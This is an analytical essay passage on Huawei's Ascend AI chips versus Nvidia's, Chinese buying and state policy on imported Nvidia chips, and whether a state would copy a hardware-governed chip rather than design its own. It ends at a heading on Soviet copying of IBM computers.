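The delay in years has shrunk less. McGuire expected Huawei to match the H200 at the end of 2027, with wide availability in 2028. On the new schedule, the 960DT would match the H200's arithmetic speed and double its bandwidth in early 2027. That is between four and five years after Nvidia began shipping the H100, which has the same arithmetic speed. In 2028 the 970 would slightly exceed the FP4 speed of Nvidia's B300, about three years after the B300's 2025 release. That delay is still within Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei will trail by three to four years until at least 2030. Nvidia also plans to release Feynman in 2028, which will reportedly use stacked logic two years before an Ascend chip does, and on a much denser process.

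Huawei's position on price has worsened. Epoch AI assumed prices of $20,000 for Huawei's 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the B300 provides 3.4 times as much FP4 arithmetic per dollar and the same memory bandwidth per dollar. By September 2026, Huawei was asking about $37,000 for the 950DT. For any buyer who can get a B300 at the normal price, that increase raises Nvidia's advantage in arithmetic per dollar to about sixfold and gives the B300 nearly twice as much bandwidth per dollar.

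## What Chinese buyers and the Chinese state chose when Nvidia chips were on offer

A Chinese company can't legally buy a B300, but since 2022 Washington has allowed several weaker Nvidia chips into China, some only temporarily. The responses to those offers are evidence that Chinese companies and officials have different preferences. The laboratories and cloud companies wanted as much computing power as they could get. The government controls imports, and since the summer of 2025 it has kept out chips that those companies were trying to buy.

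### What the laboratories train on

Chinese developers were "still using cutting-edge Nvidia chips to train their models" in December 2026, according to Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia, quoted in The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*. This is one analyst's judgement, but reports about individual laboratories are consistent with it.

Renting is now a much larger source of Nvidia computing for Chinese companies than smuggling. Miller, in *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem*, cites estimates that data centres abroad, mostly in Southeast Asia, supply a fifth of the AI computing power that Chinese technology companies use, and that this could reach a third in 2027. According to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*, the Institute for Progress had forecast nearly a third by the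 end of 2027, plus 7% from smuggled chips. Tencent reportedly signed a $1.2 billion contract with a data centre in Japan, and ByteDance and Alibaba have reportedly trained models overseas. Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, said that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had used high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand. The Information reported in 2025 that DeepSeek had developed a model on thousands of chips that had been dismantled abroad and carried into China.

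These forecasts do not account for a rule that the US Commerce Department announced on 16 November 2026. It requires data centres anywhere in the world to have an American licence to supply large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China (*China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, 2026). Demand for Huawei's 950DT then jumped. Since the chip had not changed, the jump suggests that many of the new customers had regarded Ascend as their second choice.

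Some buyers will pay far more for smuggled Nvidia chips than for a Chinese substitute. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report from November 2026, says that sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. That is more than 750,000 yuan per chip, about three times Huawei's September price for a 950DT. The H200 has about twice the 950DT's arithmetic speed in FP8, a fifth more memory bandwidth and roughly the same amount of memory. The rest of the server and the long wait for a 950DT account for some of the price difference, but some of it is probably the value of CUDA to a company that wants to train a model. Servers with Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan.

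Few smuggled chips have been traced. In *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang*, Zhao, Wee and colleagues used corporate filings to trace nearly 400 Nvidia servers to companies in Inner Mongolia, Shanghai and Anhui. Most of the servers contained H100s or H200s, and 28 contained Blackwells. At eight chips per server, that is about 3,200 chips, a tiny number compared with Huawei's output. The count covers only what three related firms disclosed in filings, so it is weak evidence of the total. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had previously said there was no evidence of smuggling, told a Senate committee on 3 December that he believed it was happening.

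A location check inside the chip would catch some of these servers. It would not stop Chinese companies from renting a chip in Malaysia, because that chip is where its exporter said it would be. If the November rule holds and renting becomes harder, smuggling and any method of defeating a location check will be worth more to Chinese companies.

### What they run models on

Huawei has, however, won a good deal of business for running finished models. DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026 after adapting it to Ascend chips and CANN. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei engineers worked with DeepSeek before the launch, that DeepSeek gave Huawei, but not Nvidia or AMD, early access to the model, and that DeepSeek's own infrastructure runs on Ascend. Alibaba and Tencent offered V4 on their clouds within hours of its release. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent then ordered Huawei's chips.

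V4 suits a chip like the 950PR. The model has up to a trillion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token, so it needs little computation for its size. The 950PR is also the only Chinese AI processor that supports FP8, according to Tom's Hardware. None of this means DeepSeek trained V4 on Ascend, and the published accounts of the adaptation are about running the model.

DeepSeek may train its next major model on Huawei chips. The Standard's *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips* says that DeepSeek will reportedly use them for that model, despite its failure to train R2 on them. Its reported plan for 160,000 of the 950DT also suggests this, because Huawei designed that chip for training as well as for generating text. At the September price, the chips alone would cost about $5.9 billion and provide the raw computing power of about 80,000 H100s. That is more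 than a company would spend on a political gesture, but DeepSeek has made the choice while it can neither buy Nvidia's best chips nor count on renting them.

The other large companies would rather not depend on Huawei. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) notes that Huawei competes with Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent in cloud computing and AI models, which gives them a reason to keep buying Nvidia's chips, and that some of them are designing their own. When Nvidia offered the RTX PRO 5500, a modest workstation card that met the American rules, the three companies ordered more than 3 million for over $35 billion, according to The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. They wanted the cards mainly for inference, which Ascend is supposed to be good enough for.

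Those orders overstate real demand, because Nvidia reportedly warned that customers might get only 5% to 10% of what they asked for, which gave them reason to ask for more than they needed. But even a tenth of the order would be 300,000 cards. NDTV Profit's *Banned From Top AI Chips, Chinese Giants Just Dropped $35 Billion* adds that Chinese buyers had earlier shown limited interest in such cut-down products, which they considered expensive for their performance. Their interest grew because of the shortage. Ascend's success at inference is therefore partly due to what was available, and the companies' orders for Ascend chips are poor evidence that they prefer them.

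### The H20 and the regulator's questions

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay under the American export thresholds. Chinese companies bought hundreds of thousands of them, earning Nvidia $12 billion to $15 billion in 2024 by Brookings' account. Early in 2025 Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent rushed to buy more to run DeepSeek's models. In April the Commerce Department blocked the H20, and Nvidia wrote off $5.5 billion. In July the department said it would license sales of the chip.

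This time China stopped the sales. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain what it called backdoor security risks in the H20 and to submit supporting documents. In its notice, the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips and said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Nvidia denied that its chips contained any backdoor. Chinese authorities then told companies not to buy the H20 over security concerns, and Nvidia stopped making it.

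The regulator does not appear to have published any evidence that an H20 could report its position or switch itself off. No American rule required either function, and the Chip Security Act had been before Congress for less than three months. So a bill about future chips gave China a reason, or at least a public justification, to reject the H20.

### The H200, approved in Washington and rationed in Beijing

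In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has more than six times the processing power of the H20. The formal rule came in January. According to The Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, it limited shipments to China to half of what Nvidia sold to American customers for domestic use, required buyers to screen their own customers, and required an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips. H200s entering the United States on their way to China also faced a 25% tariff.

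Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026) reports that the American government approved sales of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Yet by mid-May, according to Brookings, Nvidia had not sold any H200s to a Chinese company. No buyer could satisfy both governments' rules, because Washington required Chinese customers to use the chips only inside China, while Beijing had told its technology companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their operations abroad.

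The block loosened slightly over the summer. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). That month The Information reported that Chinese officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers for training. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips, and officials wanted the companies to give Chinese processors priority for inference. ByteDance and Tencent took the first deliveries in August (Tom's Hardware, *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) put each company's allowance at up to 100,000 chips. Most of these had to stay outside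 the mainland.

By early November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, according to two people who spoke to Reuters, and several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Hong Kong doesn't have the electricity to run the chips held there. The Chinese government left them in warehouses even though it was short of computing power. At one H100-equivalent each, they came to about two-thirds of the computing power that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026.

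The figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. That would be $4,000 each for 600,000 chips, whereas an eight-chip server cost around $300,000 a year earlier. At an illustrative $30,000 a chip, the revenue would cover about 80,000 chips. Nvidia may not yet have counted most of the stored chips as sold, or the two sources may have overstated the number. Even 100,000 chips in storage would have been worth more to a Chinese laboratory than anything Huawei could deliver that autumn.

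On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Beijing's restrictions could explain the halt, since chips were already piling up at the port. But American lawmakers were also investigating Nvidia's Chinese business after reports linked Huang to a former executive of Megaspeed. US authorities suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of smuggling chips, and it denies wrongdoing. Because the investigation could also explain the halt, the halt is weaker evidence of Chinese preferences than the eight months of refusal before it. Shipments do not seem to have resumed by early December.

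These episodes explain the very different figures for Nvidia's share of the Chinese market. The investment firm Bernstein put it at 66% in 2024 and thought it might fall to about 8% within a few years. Huang said in the spring of 2026 that it had dropped to zero. Brookings concluded in June that the American companies had lost the market for good, but this was premature. In the following quarter, Nvidia's $2.4 billion was close to the $3 billion a quarter that Huawei's revenue forecast implies, although Huawei expected its sales to come late in the year. All of these figures leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad or smuggle in.

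### The nearest thing to a test

The H20 episode comes closer than any other to showing how a state would treat a governed chip. Nvidia could legally sell China a useful chip, but the Chinese government said it suspected the H20 could report its location or be shut down remotely. Whether the suspicion was correct hardly matters for this question. Officials told companies not to buy the chip, and the orders went to Chinese designers, chiefly Huawei. Officials could instead have let companies buy the H20 and accepted the risk, had engineers inspect it and disable anything they found, or encouraged someone to manufacture a clean version. Nothing on the public record suggests that anyone tried to make an H20 without the suspect functions.

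But China gave up little by refusing the H20. It had less than a sixth of the H200's processing power, and on paper a 910C does nearly five times as much arithmetic as the H20. The H200 was more tempting, and some Chinese companies did get it, though the state let in only a fraction of what they wanted.

The H200 also came with conditions that resemble governance, though they were in the licence rather than the chip. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and the January rule required them to pass through an American laboratory before going to China. An official who already suspected backdoors might well have worried about this step, although Chinese officials do not seem to have complained about it publicly.

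Chinese companies reacted to the conditions differently from their government. According to a congressional summary reported by Khaleej Times, Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, testified that Nvidia had shown the proposed terms to Alibaba, ByteDance and others, and that they had sent back edits. It is not known whether the Commerce Department used the edits. A company that edits the terms of a sale is willing to accept some of them, so these companies would probably accept a governed chip if it was good enough and their government allowed it.

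### Why the state refused

Reuters reported that a university with deep ties to the Chinese military bought H200s in October 2026, despite being on an American blacklist. If officials had refused Nvidia chips out of fear of hidden functions, they should have been strictest with buyers this sensitive. The security services would probably have stopped the purchase if they had been consulted and believed that the chip could report its position to Washington.

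The rest of the record is mixed on whether officials feared a remote shutdown. Reserving inference for Chinese chips fits that fear, because a shutdown would stop services that millions of people were using, whereas a laboratory could move a training run to other chips and resume from a saved copy. Telling companies to keep their Nvidia hardware abroad makes no sense if officials feared a shutdown, because the United States can cut off a data centre in Malaysia far more easily than one in Inner Mongolia, and in November it started to do so. Sending the chips abroad does keep them out of data centres in China, which would matter more to someone worried about spying.

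A chip with no hidden circuit can still be a security worry, because Washington can cut off the supply. The American government allowed the H20, blocked it and allowed it again within a few months, and Brookings thinks Chinese officials concluded that any chip they came to rely on could disappear the same way. Brookings quotes the analyst Paul Triolo, who describes the risk as dependence on a platform that Washington "has repeatedly demonstrated it is willing to restrict". A licence that expires inside the chip would cut off access automatically, as the Commerce Department did by regulation in April 2025. A state with this worry would object to a governed chip even if the governing functions were completely public and did only what the Americans said they did.

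Protecting domestic suppliers explains more of the details, since the limits were roughly tightest where Chinese chips are good enough and loosest where they aren't. Officials allowed a limited number of H200s for training, which Ascend does badly, and reserved inference for Chinese processors. Tom's Hardware reports that the government was pushing domestic suppliers to cover up to 80% of demand. China's request for looser HBM controls also fits this aim, since its own accelerators use HBM.

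Brookings points to a precedent in the card industry. China kept Visa and Mastercard out of domestic payments while its own network, UnionPay, caught up. China lost a World Trade Organization case over this in 2012, but Mastercard did not process its first domestic transaction until 2024. Merchants had to accept worse service in the meantime, much as AI laboratories are doing now.

Renting doesn't fit this explanation well. Every Nvidia chip that ByteDance rents in Malaysia could in principle have been an Ascend order, yet China's Commerce Ministry complained that the American rule against renting violated the understandings between the two presidents. The likely reason is that Huawei can't fill the orders it already has, so renting takes few sales from it. Brookings' other argument, that Chinese companies don't need American chips, is much less convincing given the orders for 3 million workstation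 cards and the high price of smuggled servers.

McGuire, writing in December 2025, thought the refusal of the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic". China makes so few AI chips, he reasoned, that any American ones would help, so officials either didn't understand how short of chips they were or were refusing the H20 to get better ones. He thought the second far more likely. He left out a third possibility, that officials understood the shortage and accepted it in order to build up their own industry.

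If China refused the H20 to get a better chip, it should have bought the H200, which Trump offered about four months after the H20 guidance. Instead it bought none for eight months and has rationed them since. The refusal could still have been a negotiating tactic if the real target was Blackwell, which Nvidia had also asked permission to sell. In November Trump suggested that he might allow Blackwell sales in two or three years, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. But chip controls were not a major topic when Trump met Xi in May, according to the US trade representative, and China's account of their November meeting did not mention AI chips. Officials may have raised Blackwell in private, but without some sign that they did, refusing the H20 and then the H200 looks more like a policy than a negotiating tactic.

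The explanation that fits the record best is that the Chinese government wanted to protect domestic chipmakers and distrusted American supply. Hidden functions may have worried some officials, but they seem to have served mainly as the stated reason for refusing the H20. Removing the controls from a governed chip might therefore not have changed the government's decision much. It also held back the H200, without, as far as anyone has reported, repeating the accusation it had made against the H20. Reuters attributes the limits on the H200 to reluctance to depend on American technology.

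The workstation cards will be another test. Nvidia has told customers to expect the first commercial deliveries in early 2027, and the cards are meant for inference, the market Beijing has tried to reserve for Chinese chips. If officials admit them in large numbers, the government cares more about relieving the chip shortage than about protecting Huawei. If the cards end up in Hong Kong with the H200s, protecting Huawei becomes a more likely motive, because a workstation card is hardly worth holding out for and the regulator has not publicly alleged any problem with this one.

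## What a copy would have changed: the engineering argument

Nobody seems to have manufactured a copy of any Nvidia AI chip, possibly because a copy wouldn't have helped much. SMIC's factories and the shortage of HBM cause many of Ascend's problems, and a chip with Nvidia's design would have come out of the same factories and needed the same memory. But Huawei's architecture and software also hold Ascend back, and a copy might have helped with those. How much would have depended on which Nvidia chip Huawei copied.

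### The Nvidia chips worth copying

The A100, released in 2020, would have been the easiest to make. According to McGuire, it was the last chip Nvidia made on a 7 nm-class process, the same class as SMIC's. But the A100 does 312 trillion FP16 operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 5,000, compared with about 6,400 for the 910B. Nvidia spent some of the A100's silicon on high-precision arithmetic for scientific computing, which AI models don't use. Copying it would have taken Huawei a lot of work and produced a slower chip than the one it had.

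The H100 is much more tempting, with a TPP of 15,800, but TSMC makes it on a denser process, and its 814 mm² die is close to the largest that can be printed, about 850 mm². By a common estimate, TSMC's 5 nm-class process fits about 138 million transistors into a square millimetre, while Epoch AI gives 113 million for SMIC's N+3. At that ratio, the H100's circuits would take up about 1,000 mm² at SMIC, so a copyist would have to cut the chip in two and design a fast link between the halves, which Nvidia's H100 layout does not include. Blackwell has such a link, but each of its two dies is about as large as an H100, so each would have to be split too.

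Because a layout is tied to one foundry's process, SMIC also couldn't print Nvidia's unchanged. A copyist who had stolen the layout file would have to recover the netlist, the list of logic gates and the connections between them. A foundry can extract this directly from the file, according to *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (2025). Engineers would then have to place all the gates again using SMIC's building blocks, route the wires, and check that every signal still arrived on time. The circuits that talk to memory and to other chips would take more work, because they depend on how one foundry's transistors behave electrically. Huawei had to do much of this when it moved its own design from TSMC to SMIC, but it had the source files and the engineers who wrote them.

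### What defects do to a large die

The simple yield formula, $Y = e^{-DA}$, allows a rough comparison between Huawei's dies and a copy of Nvidia's. Epoch AI's assumption that 70% of Huawei's 137 mm² phone dies work implies a defect density of

$$D = \frac{-\ln 0.70}{1.37\text{ cm}^2} \approx 0.26\text{ per cm}^2$$

At this density, about 35% of 400 mm² dies (the 950's size) would have no defect, 18% of 665 mm² dies (the 910C's), and 12% of 814 mm² dies (the H100's). Each Ascend chip needs two good dies, so the wafer area that SMIC must use for one chip is

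$$\frac{2 \times 4.00}{0.353} \approx 23\text{ cm}^2 \text{ for a 950, and } \frac{2 \times 6.65}{0.177} \approx 75\text{ cm}^2 \text{ for a 910C}$$

A 950 therefore takes less than a third of the wafer area of a 910C but has 62.5% of its TPP, so a wafer of 950s provides about twice as much TPP as a wafer of 910Cs. That is a good reason to release the 950 even though each chip is less powerful.

The next table applies the same defect density to possible copies. The last row shows the H100 redrawn for SMIC as two 500 mm² dies.

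| Design | Dies | Share without a defect | Wafer area per chip | Wafer area per 1,000 TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 copy | 1 × 826 mm² | 12% | 71 cm² | 14 cm² |
| 910C | 2 × 665 mm² | 18% | 75 cm² | 5.9 cm² |
| H100 copy, if it fitted at its original size | 1 × 814 mm² | 12% | 68 cm² | 4.3 cm² |
| 950 | 2 × 400 mm² | 35% | 23 cm² | 2.8 cm² |
| H100 copy, cut in two | 2 × 500 mm² | 27% | 37 cm² | 2.3 cm² |

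On these numbers, the H100 split into two halves does slightly better than the 950. But the H100 would run slower if SMIC made it instead of TSMC, which the table doesn't account for. TSMC advertised its 5 nm-class process as about 15% faster than its 7 nm-class one, and a 15% loss of speed would raise the H100's last figure to 2.7 cm², about the same as the 950's. The SMIC version would also use more power than the original.

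The 70% yield is Epoch AI's assumption, and SMIC doesn't publish its yields. If half of the phone dies worked, the working share would fall to 13% of the 950's dies and 3.5% of the 910C's, and a 950 would take less than a sixth of a 910C's wafer area. If 90% worked, a 950 would take about half. Smaller dies save silicon in every case, and they save the most when yields are lowest.

The formula is also too strict, because designers can switch off broken cores, the repeated blocks that do the arithmetic. Suppose, for illustration, that cores cover 60% of each die and, generously, that a defect in a core does no harm. Then only the other 40% has to be free of defects, and the share of working dies rises to 66% for the 950 and 50% for the 910C. On those assumptions, an H100 split into two halves would beat the 950 by about a fifth, even with the slower transistors.

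The yield argument explains why Huawei made its dies smaller, but it doesn't rule out copying. A copier could also have had small dies by splitting Nvidia's chip in two. That would have meant redrawing every layer and designing a new link between the halves, which is most of the physical design work for a new chip.

### Memory

Huawei was shorter of HBM than of wafers, so a design's performance per memory stack matters more than its performance per wafer. The 910C has eight stacks and a TPP of about 1,600 per stack. The A100 has five stacks and a TPP of about 1,000 per stack. The H100 also has five, but its TPP is nearly 3,200 per stack, so a copy of it would have provided about twice as much TPP as the 910C from the same number of stacks.

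This is the best hardware argument for copying, but the H100 needs HBM3, and according to Epoch AI the Samsung memory that China had stockpiled was largely the older HBM2E. A team copying the chip could have redesigned its memory interface to accept HBM2E. At the 910C's rate of 0.4 TB/s per stack, five stacks would supply 2 TB/s, about 60% of the H100's bandwidth. That chip would process prompts well but generate text slowly.

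Epoch AI finds the same pattern across the two companies' whole output. In 2026 Nvidia's chips have about 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte of memory as Huawei's would with only Chinese HBM, but about the same bandwidth per gigabyte. Epoch AI also warns that more computing power per gigabyte takes more logic silicon, and that SMIC could become the bottleneck. Nvidia can get the extra silicon because TSMC makes its dies.

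Huawei chose to make a chip, the 950PR, that probably needs no HBM. By Epoch AI's figures, the 950PR accounts for about 43% of the computing power Huawei will make in 2026. Epoch AI suspects the memory may even be a custom type that CXMT made for Huawei, because a company that designs its own chip around one supplier's memory has less reason to follow an industry standard. If TrendForce is right that the memory is HBM, this advantage mostly disappears.

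A copy of the RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell, an Nvidia chip without HBM, would also have needed a new memory interface. The chip uses GDDR7, a fast memory for graphics cards, while the memory CXMT could make in quantity in early 2026 was LPDDR.

### What Huawei could do with a design of its own

Because Huawei designs its own dies, it could use one logic die for both the 950PR and the 950DT and change only the memory. It could also put two 910B dies into one package and sell it as the 910C, which let it use dies it already had. A company with a copy of Nvidia's layout could do these things only after learning the design well enough to change it.

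Huawei also adopted SIMT, the programming model behind CUDA, without copying a chip. Epoch AI points out that Huawei used die area for this while it was shrinking the dies. Huawei must have thought easier programming was worth losing some arithmetic capacity.

SIMT support gives Huawei some of the benefit of a copy. A programmer can keep the structure of an algorithm written for CUDA, but has to recompile the code with CANN, replace any Nvidia library that CANN doesn't match, and tune the result. A true copy would run the compiled program unchanged. The difference is large for a laboratory with years of hand-tuned CUDA code, but small for a company that wants to run a popular open model through vLLM, because someone else has already done the porting.

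Huawei's plan for stacking logic, LogicFolding, also depends on having control of the design, because engineers must split individual blocks of circuitry between the layers rather than stack two finished dies. Signals then cross short vertical connections instead of running along longer wires, which lets the chip run faster or use less power. Huawei reports that folding its 2026 phone processor increased transistor density by 54%, cut power by 41% and raised peak clock speed by 13%. Epoch AI notes that the power and speed gains come from different settings, so no phone gets both at once. Even on the phone chip, Huawei folds only the most critical parts.

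A second reason to build upwards is that a chip's arithmetic grows with its area, while its memory and links connect along its edges. If the die doubles in both width and length, it has four times the arithmetic but only twice the edge. Stacking logic on logic makes this worse, so Huawei also wants to bond memory directly above or below the logic and connect it across the whole face of the die.

American export rules leave this path fairly open. Epoch AI lists the machines that align and bond wafers as uncontrolled, but the rules cover the tools that fill the vertical connections with metal. The Dutch company Besi, which makes some of the bonding machines, got about 27% of its sales from China in the first half of 2025 and 45% by the fourth quarter. That fits a Chinese push into stacking, though Huawei isn't Besi's only possible customer there. However, the first folded Ascend isn't due until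 2030, so the plan can't explain why Huawei didn't copy a chip in 2022.

### The case for copying

A copy would have come with software. Nvidia has spent nearly two decades on CUDA, and most AI researchers learned on it. Patel and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that using Huawei chips had delayed DeepSeek's next model, and that DeepSeek still served most of its output on Western hardware. Huawei has worked on CANN, its alternative to CUDA, since 2018 and has not caught up, so a state that started now could expect to wait just as long.

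Nvidia's designs are also known to work. A new accelerator can have faults that its designers discover only when the first chips come back from the foundry, and fixing them can take most of a year. A team copying an Nvidia design would know from the start that the logic was right, although the redrawn chip could still have timing and power faults.

If a team had started copying the H100 at the end of 2022 and taken three years to redraw it, the team would have finished about when Huawei finished the 950. The copy would have had twice the 950's arithmetic throughput, less whatever it lost to SMIC's slower transistors. Three years is a guess, and nobody has shown that anyone can redraw an 80-billion-transistor chip for another foundry.

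Copying also scales better than physical tampering. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of the mechanisms proposed for governed chips, accepts that a state with a good failure-analysis laboratory could edit a chip's circuits with an ion beam, probe it for secrets, or reverse-engineer it completely, but considers editing or probing thousands of chips one by one economically implausible. A state that reverse-engineers a chip to manufacture it does the hard part once and can then make as many as its foundry allows. Exploiting a firmware flaw also scales, however. If somebody finds a flaw that lets them turn off the licence check on every chip of a given model, smuggled originals become cheaper than copies.

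Huawei is willing to copy. Patel and colleagues report that it created a company called SiCarrier to copy foreign chipmaking tools, and that it has bought over $9 billion of tools, both to equip its own factories and to take apart and copy. Huawei can't buy these tools freely or invent them easily, but it already had an accelerator.

### How much the software is worth

The reported test results put a rough limit on what better software could add. On paper a 910C has 81% of an H100's TPP. If it really delivers only 60% of an H100's performance, as DeepSeek reportedly found, then about a quarter of its capacity goes missing:

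$$\frac{0.60}{0.81} \approx 0.74$$

A copy that ran CUDA perfectly might recover that lost quarter and do about 35% more work than an Ascend with the same specifications. Zuo and colleagues found no such loss on the system Huawei's engineers tuned for DeepSeek-R1, so the gain would be close to zero for a customer Huawei was willing to help that much. For comparison, in the simple model, changing from the 910C's die size to the 950's roughly doubled the arithmetic SMIC gets from a wafer.

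A copy's software advantage looks modest for inference, and Huawei can reduce it by hiring more engineers. The advantage matters more for training, because a run that never finishes loses all its work. A laboratory that wanted to train a frontier model in 2024 or 2025 would surely have preferred a working copy of an H100 to a 910C, but it could also rent real H100s in Malaysia, which made a copy less urgent.

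The software advantage would probably shrink with time as well. Nvidia updates CUDA constantly and could make new versions refuse to run on a chip without a genuine Nvidia key. A governed chip makes this easier. *Secure, Governable Chips* (CNAS, 2024) describes a security module that blocks the chip unless it has valid, up-to-date firmware and, where required, a current licence. A copyist who left out that module would need firmware that works without it, and a team that could write and maintain such firmware would be well on the way to being the kind of software team Huawei has built for CANN.

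A state could avoid the module by copying an older chip that never had one. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to make the hardware secure enough, so a state would have plenty of warning before governed chips arrived and could copy the last generation without controls. The H100 and Blackwell both currently lack controls, so adding them to the next generation would create a new reason to copy only if that generation were much better.

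### When Huawei could use TSMC

In 2023 and 2024 Huawei got dies from TSMC through Sophgo. Most of the obstacles to copying would not have applied at TSMC. It had already made the A100 on its 7 nm-class process, so nobody would have needed to redraw the design. Patel and colleagues also believe Huawei got a server processor made on TSMC's 5 nm-class process, which would have made it possible to copy even an H100. In both cases Huawei ordered chips it had designed itself.

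This looks like good evidence that Huawei preferred its own design, but one could object that it had no choice, because TSMC would have recognised a copy of Nvidia's. TSMC keeps Nvidia's layout files and could compare a new order with them by computer. Nvidia is also one of TSMC's biggest customers, so TSMC would have had a strong reason to refuse an order for A100s from anyone else.

The objection is partly right, but Huawei's own design carried a similar risk of detection. TSMC knew the original 910 and still took a long time to raise the alarm, which IFP's *The H20 Problem* attributes to a lack of oversight. An exact copy of an A100 would have been much riskier, but changing the layout enough to get past a computer check would have meant redrawing it, which is the work that going to TSMC was supposed to save.

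Huawei would also have needed the chip's design file, and nothing public suggests that it ever had one. Until October 2023, other Chinese companies could legally buy the A800, an A100 with slower links, so it would have made little sense to risk a criminal case to manufacture the chip.

Huawei's orders at SMIC are a cleaner test of the objection. Nobody at SMIC would report a copied Nvidia chip to Washington, yet Huawei had its own designs made there too, from the first 910B to the 950, so fear of recognition can't explain that choice. Huawei may have kept to its own designs because a copy would have needed a redrawn layout, or because it already had customers, engineers and software committed to Ascend. The second explanation seems likelier because it fits both foundries. It wouldn't apply to a state whose firms had never designed an accelerator, so Huawei's orders are weak evidence of what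 such a state would do.

### Copies in the literature on governed chips

Writers on hardware governance have mostly not asked whether a state would copy a governed chip or design its own. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, list secretly making powerful chips without the governing mechanism as one way to cheat on an agreement, but they don't distinguish between copied and new designs. They accept that the technology could not stop a country that makes its own chips from leaving the mechanism out. They think the states would have to keep renegotiating the terms and inspectors would have to visit the factories.

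Other papers also put the control at the foundry. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes inspecting chip factories to check that they make only authorised designs. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that new chips are much easier to track than those already sold, because a few factories make nearly all the advanced ones, and warns that the ability to track them would be hard to regain once lost. A foundry inspector would object to a copy as much as to an unauthorised original, so the distinction hardly matters for this kind of control.

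It matters more in a country that admits inspectors to its data centres. A copy might look like the governed original from the outside, and its owner could try to pass it off as one. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing a random sample of one device in a thousand and imaging some of them in detail. They propose this for catching sabotaged chips as they leave the factory, but the arithmetic would be the same for copies mixed in with originals. With $n$ false chips, the chance of picking at least one is

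$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^n$$

or 63% for a thousand chips and over 99% for five thousand. A large cluster of copies would be hard to hide for long. A state with its own design would have no reason to pretend, since everybody can see that an Ascend isn't an Nvidia chip.

Suspicion also counts against copying. China's regulator accused Nvidia of building backdoors into the H20. If Chinese officials believed that, a copy of the H20 would worry them too, because copying a netlist also copies anything its designers hid in it. Removing the known security module wouldn't be enough. Engineers would have to understand every other block well enough to be sure it was harmless, and by then they could probably design their own. Aarne and Petrie recall the long-standing suspicion that the US NSA planted subtle weaknesses in two encryption standards, and they expect that some states may accept only a *de novo*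 design (one drawn from scratch) for the governing parts of a chip. They mean a design that rival states draw up together, but a government that distrusts another country's security module has at least as much reason to distrust the accelerator around it.

A buyer with only mild suspicions has cheaper options than designing its own chip or copying one, such as blocking outside connections to its data centre. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025) pointed out that a remote shutdown can't reach a chip in such a data centre. The chip would keep working unless its makers had designed it to stop when it lost contact, and only that design gives a state any reason to tamper or copy. An expiring licence works that way, but an owner can ignore a location check without consequence unless a penalty is attached.

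CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) argues that blanket export controls give foreign firms an incentive to drop American suppliers, and that controls inside the chip would allow narrower rules and weaken that incentive. That may be right for a cloud company in Malaysia or the Gulf, but it seems unlikely to hold in China after the H20 episode.

The design of the controls would also affect how easily a copyist could leave them out. Aarne and Petrie observe that manufacturers often integrate security features tightly with the rest of a chip, so that other companies can't easily adopt those features alone. The same integration would make the features hard to remove from a copy. Aarne and Petrie prefer a separate processor that monitors the accelerator inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. A copyist could leave out the enclosure and copy only the accelerator, which would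 be an ordinary chip. But a separate enclosure could also hold another manufacturer's accelerator, and Aarne and Petrie discuss an arrangement in which each bloc builds the enclosures for the other bloc's chips. Under such an agreement, China could put Ascends in American enclosures, and the United States could put Nvidia chips in Chinese ones.

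## Comparable cases: where states and their firms copied and where they designed

Huawei already had its own accelerator when it lost access to TSMC. Other states and firms have faced similar choices from different starting points, and some copied. The Soviet Union is the clearest example, because the government itself decided to copy and set aside Soviet computer designs to do so. In China, the evidence of copying mostly concerns chip manufacturing. Chinese processor firms have generally licensed a foreign design or designed their own.

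### The Soviet decision to follow IBM

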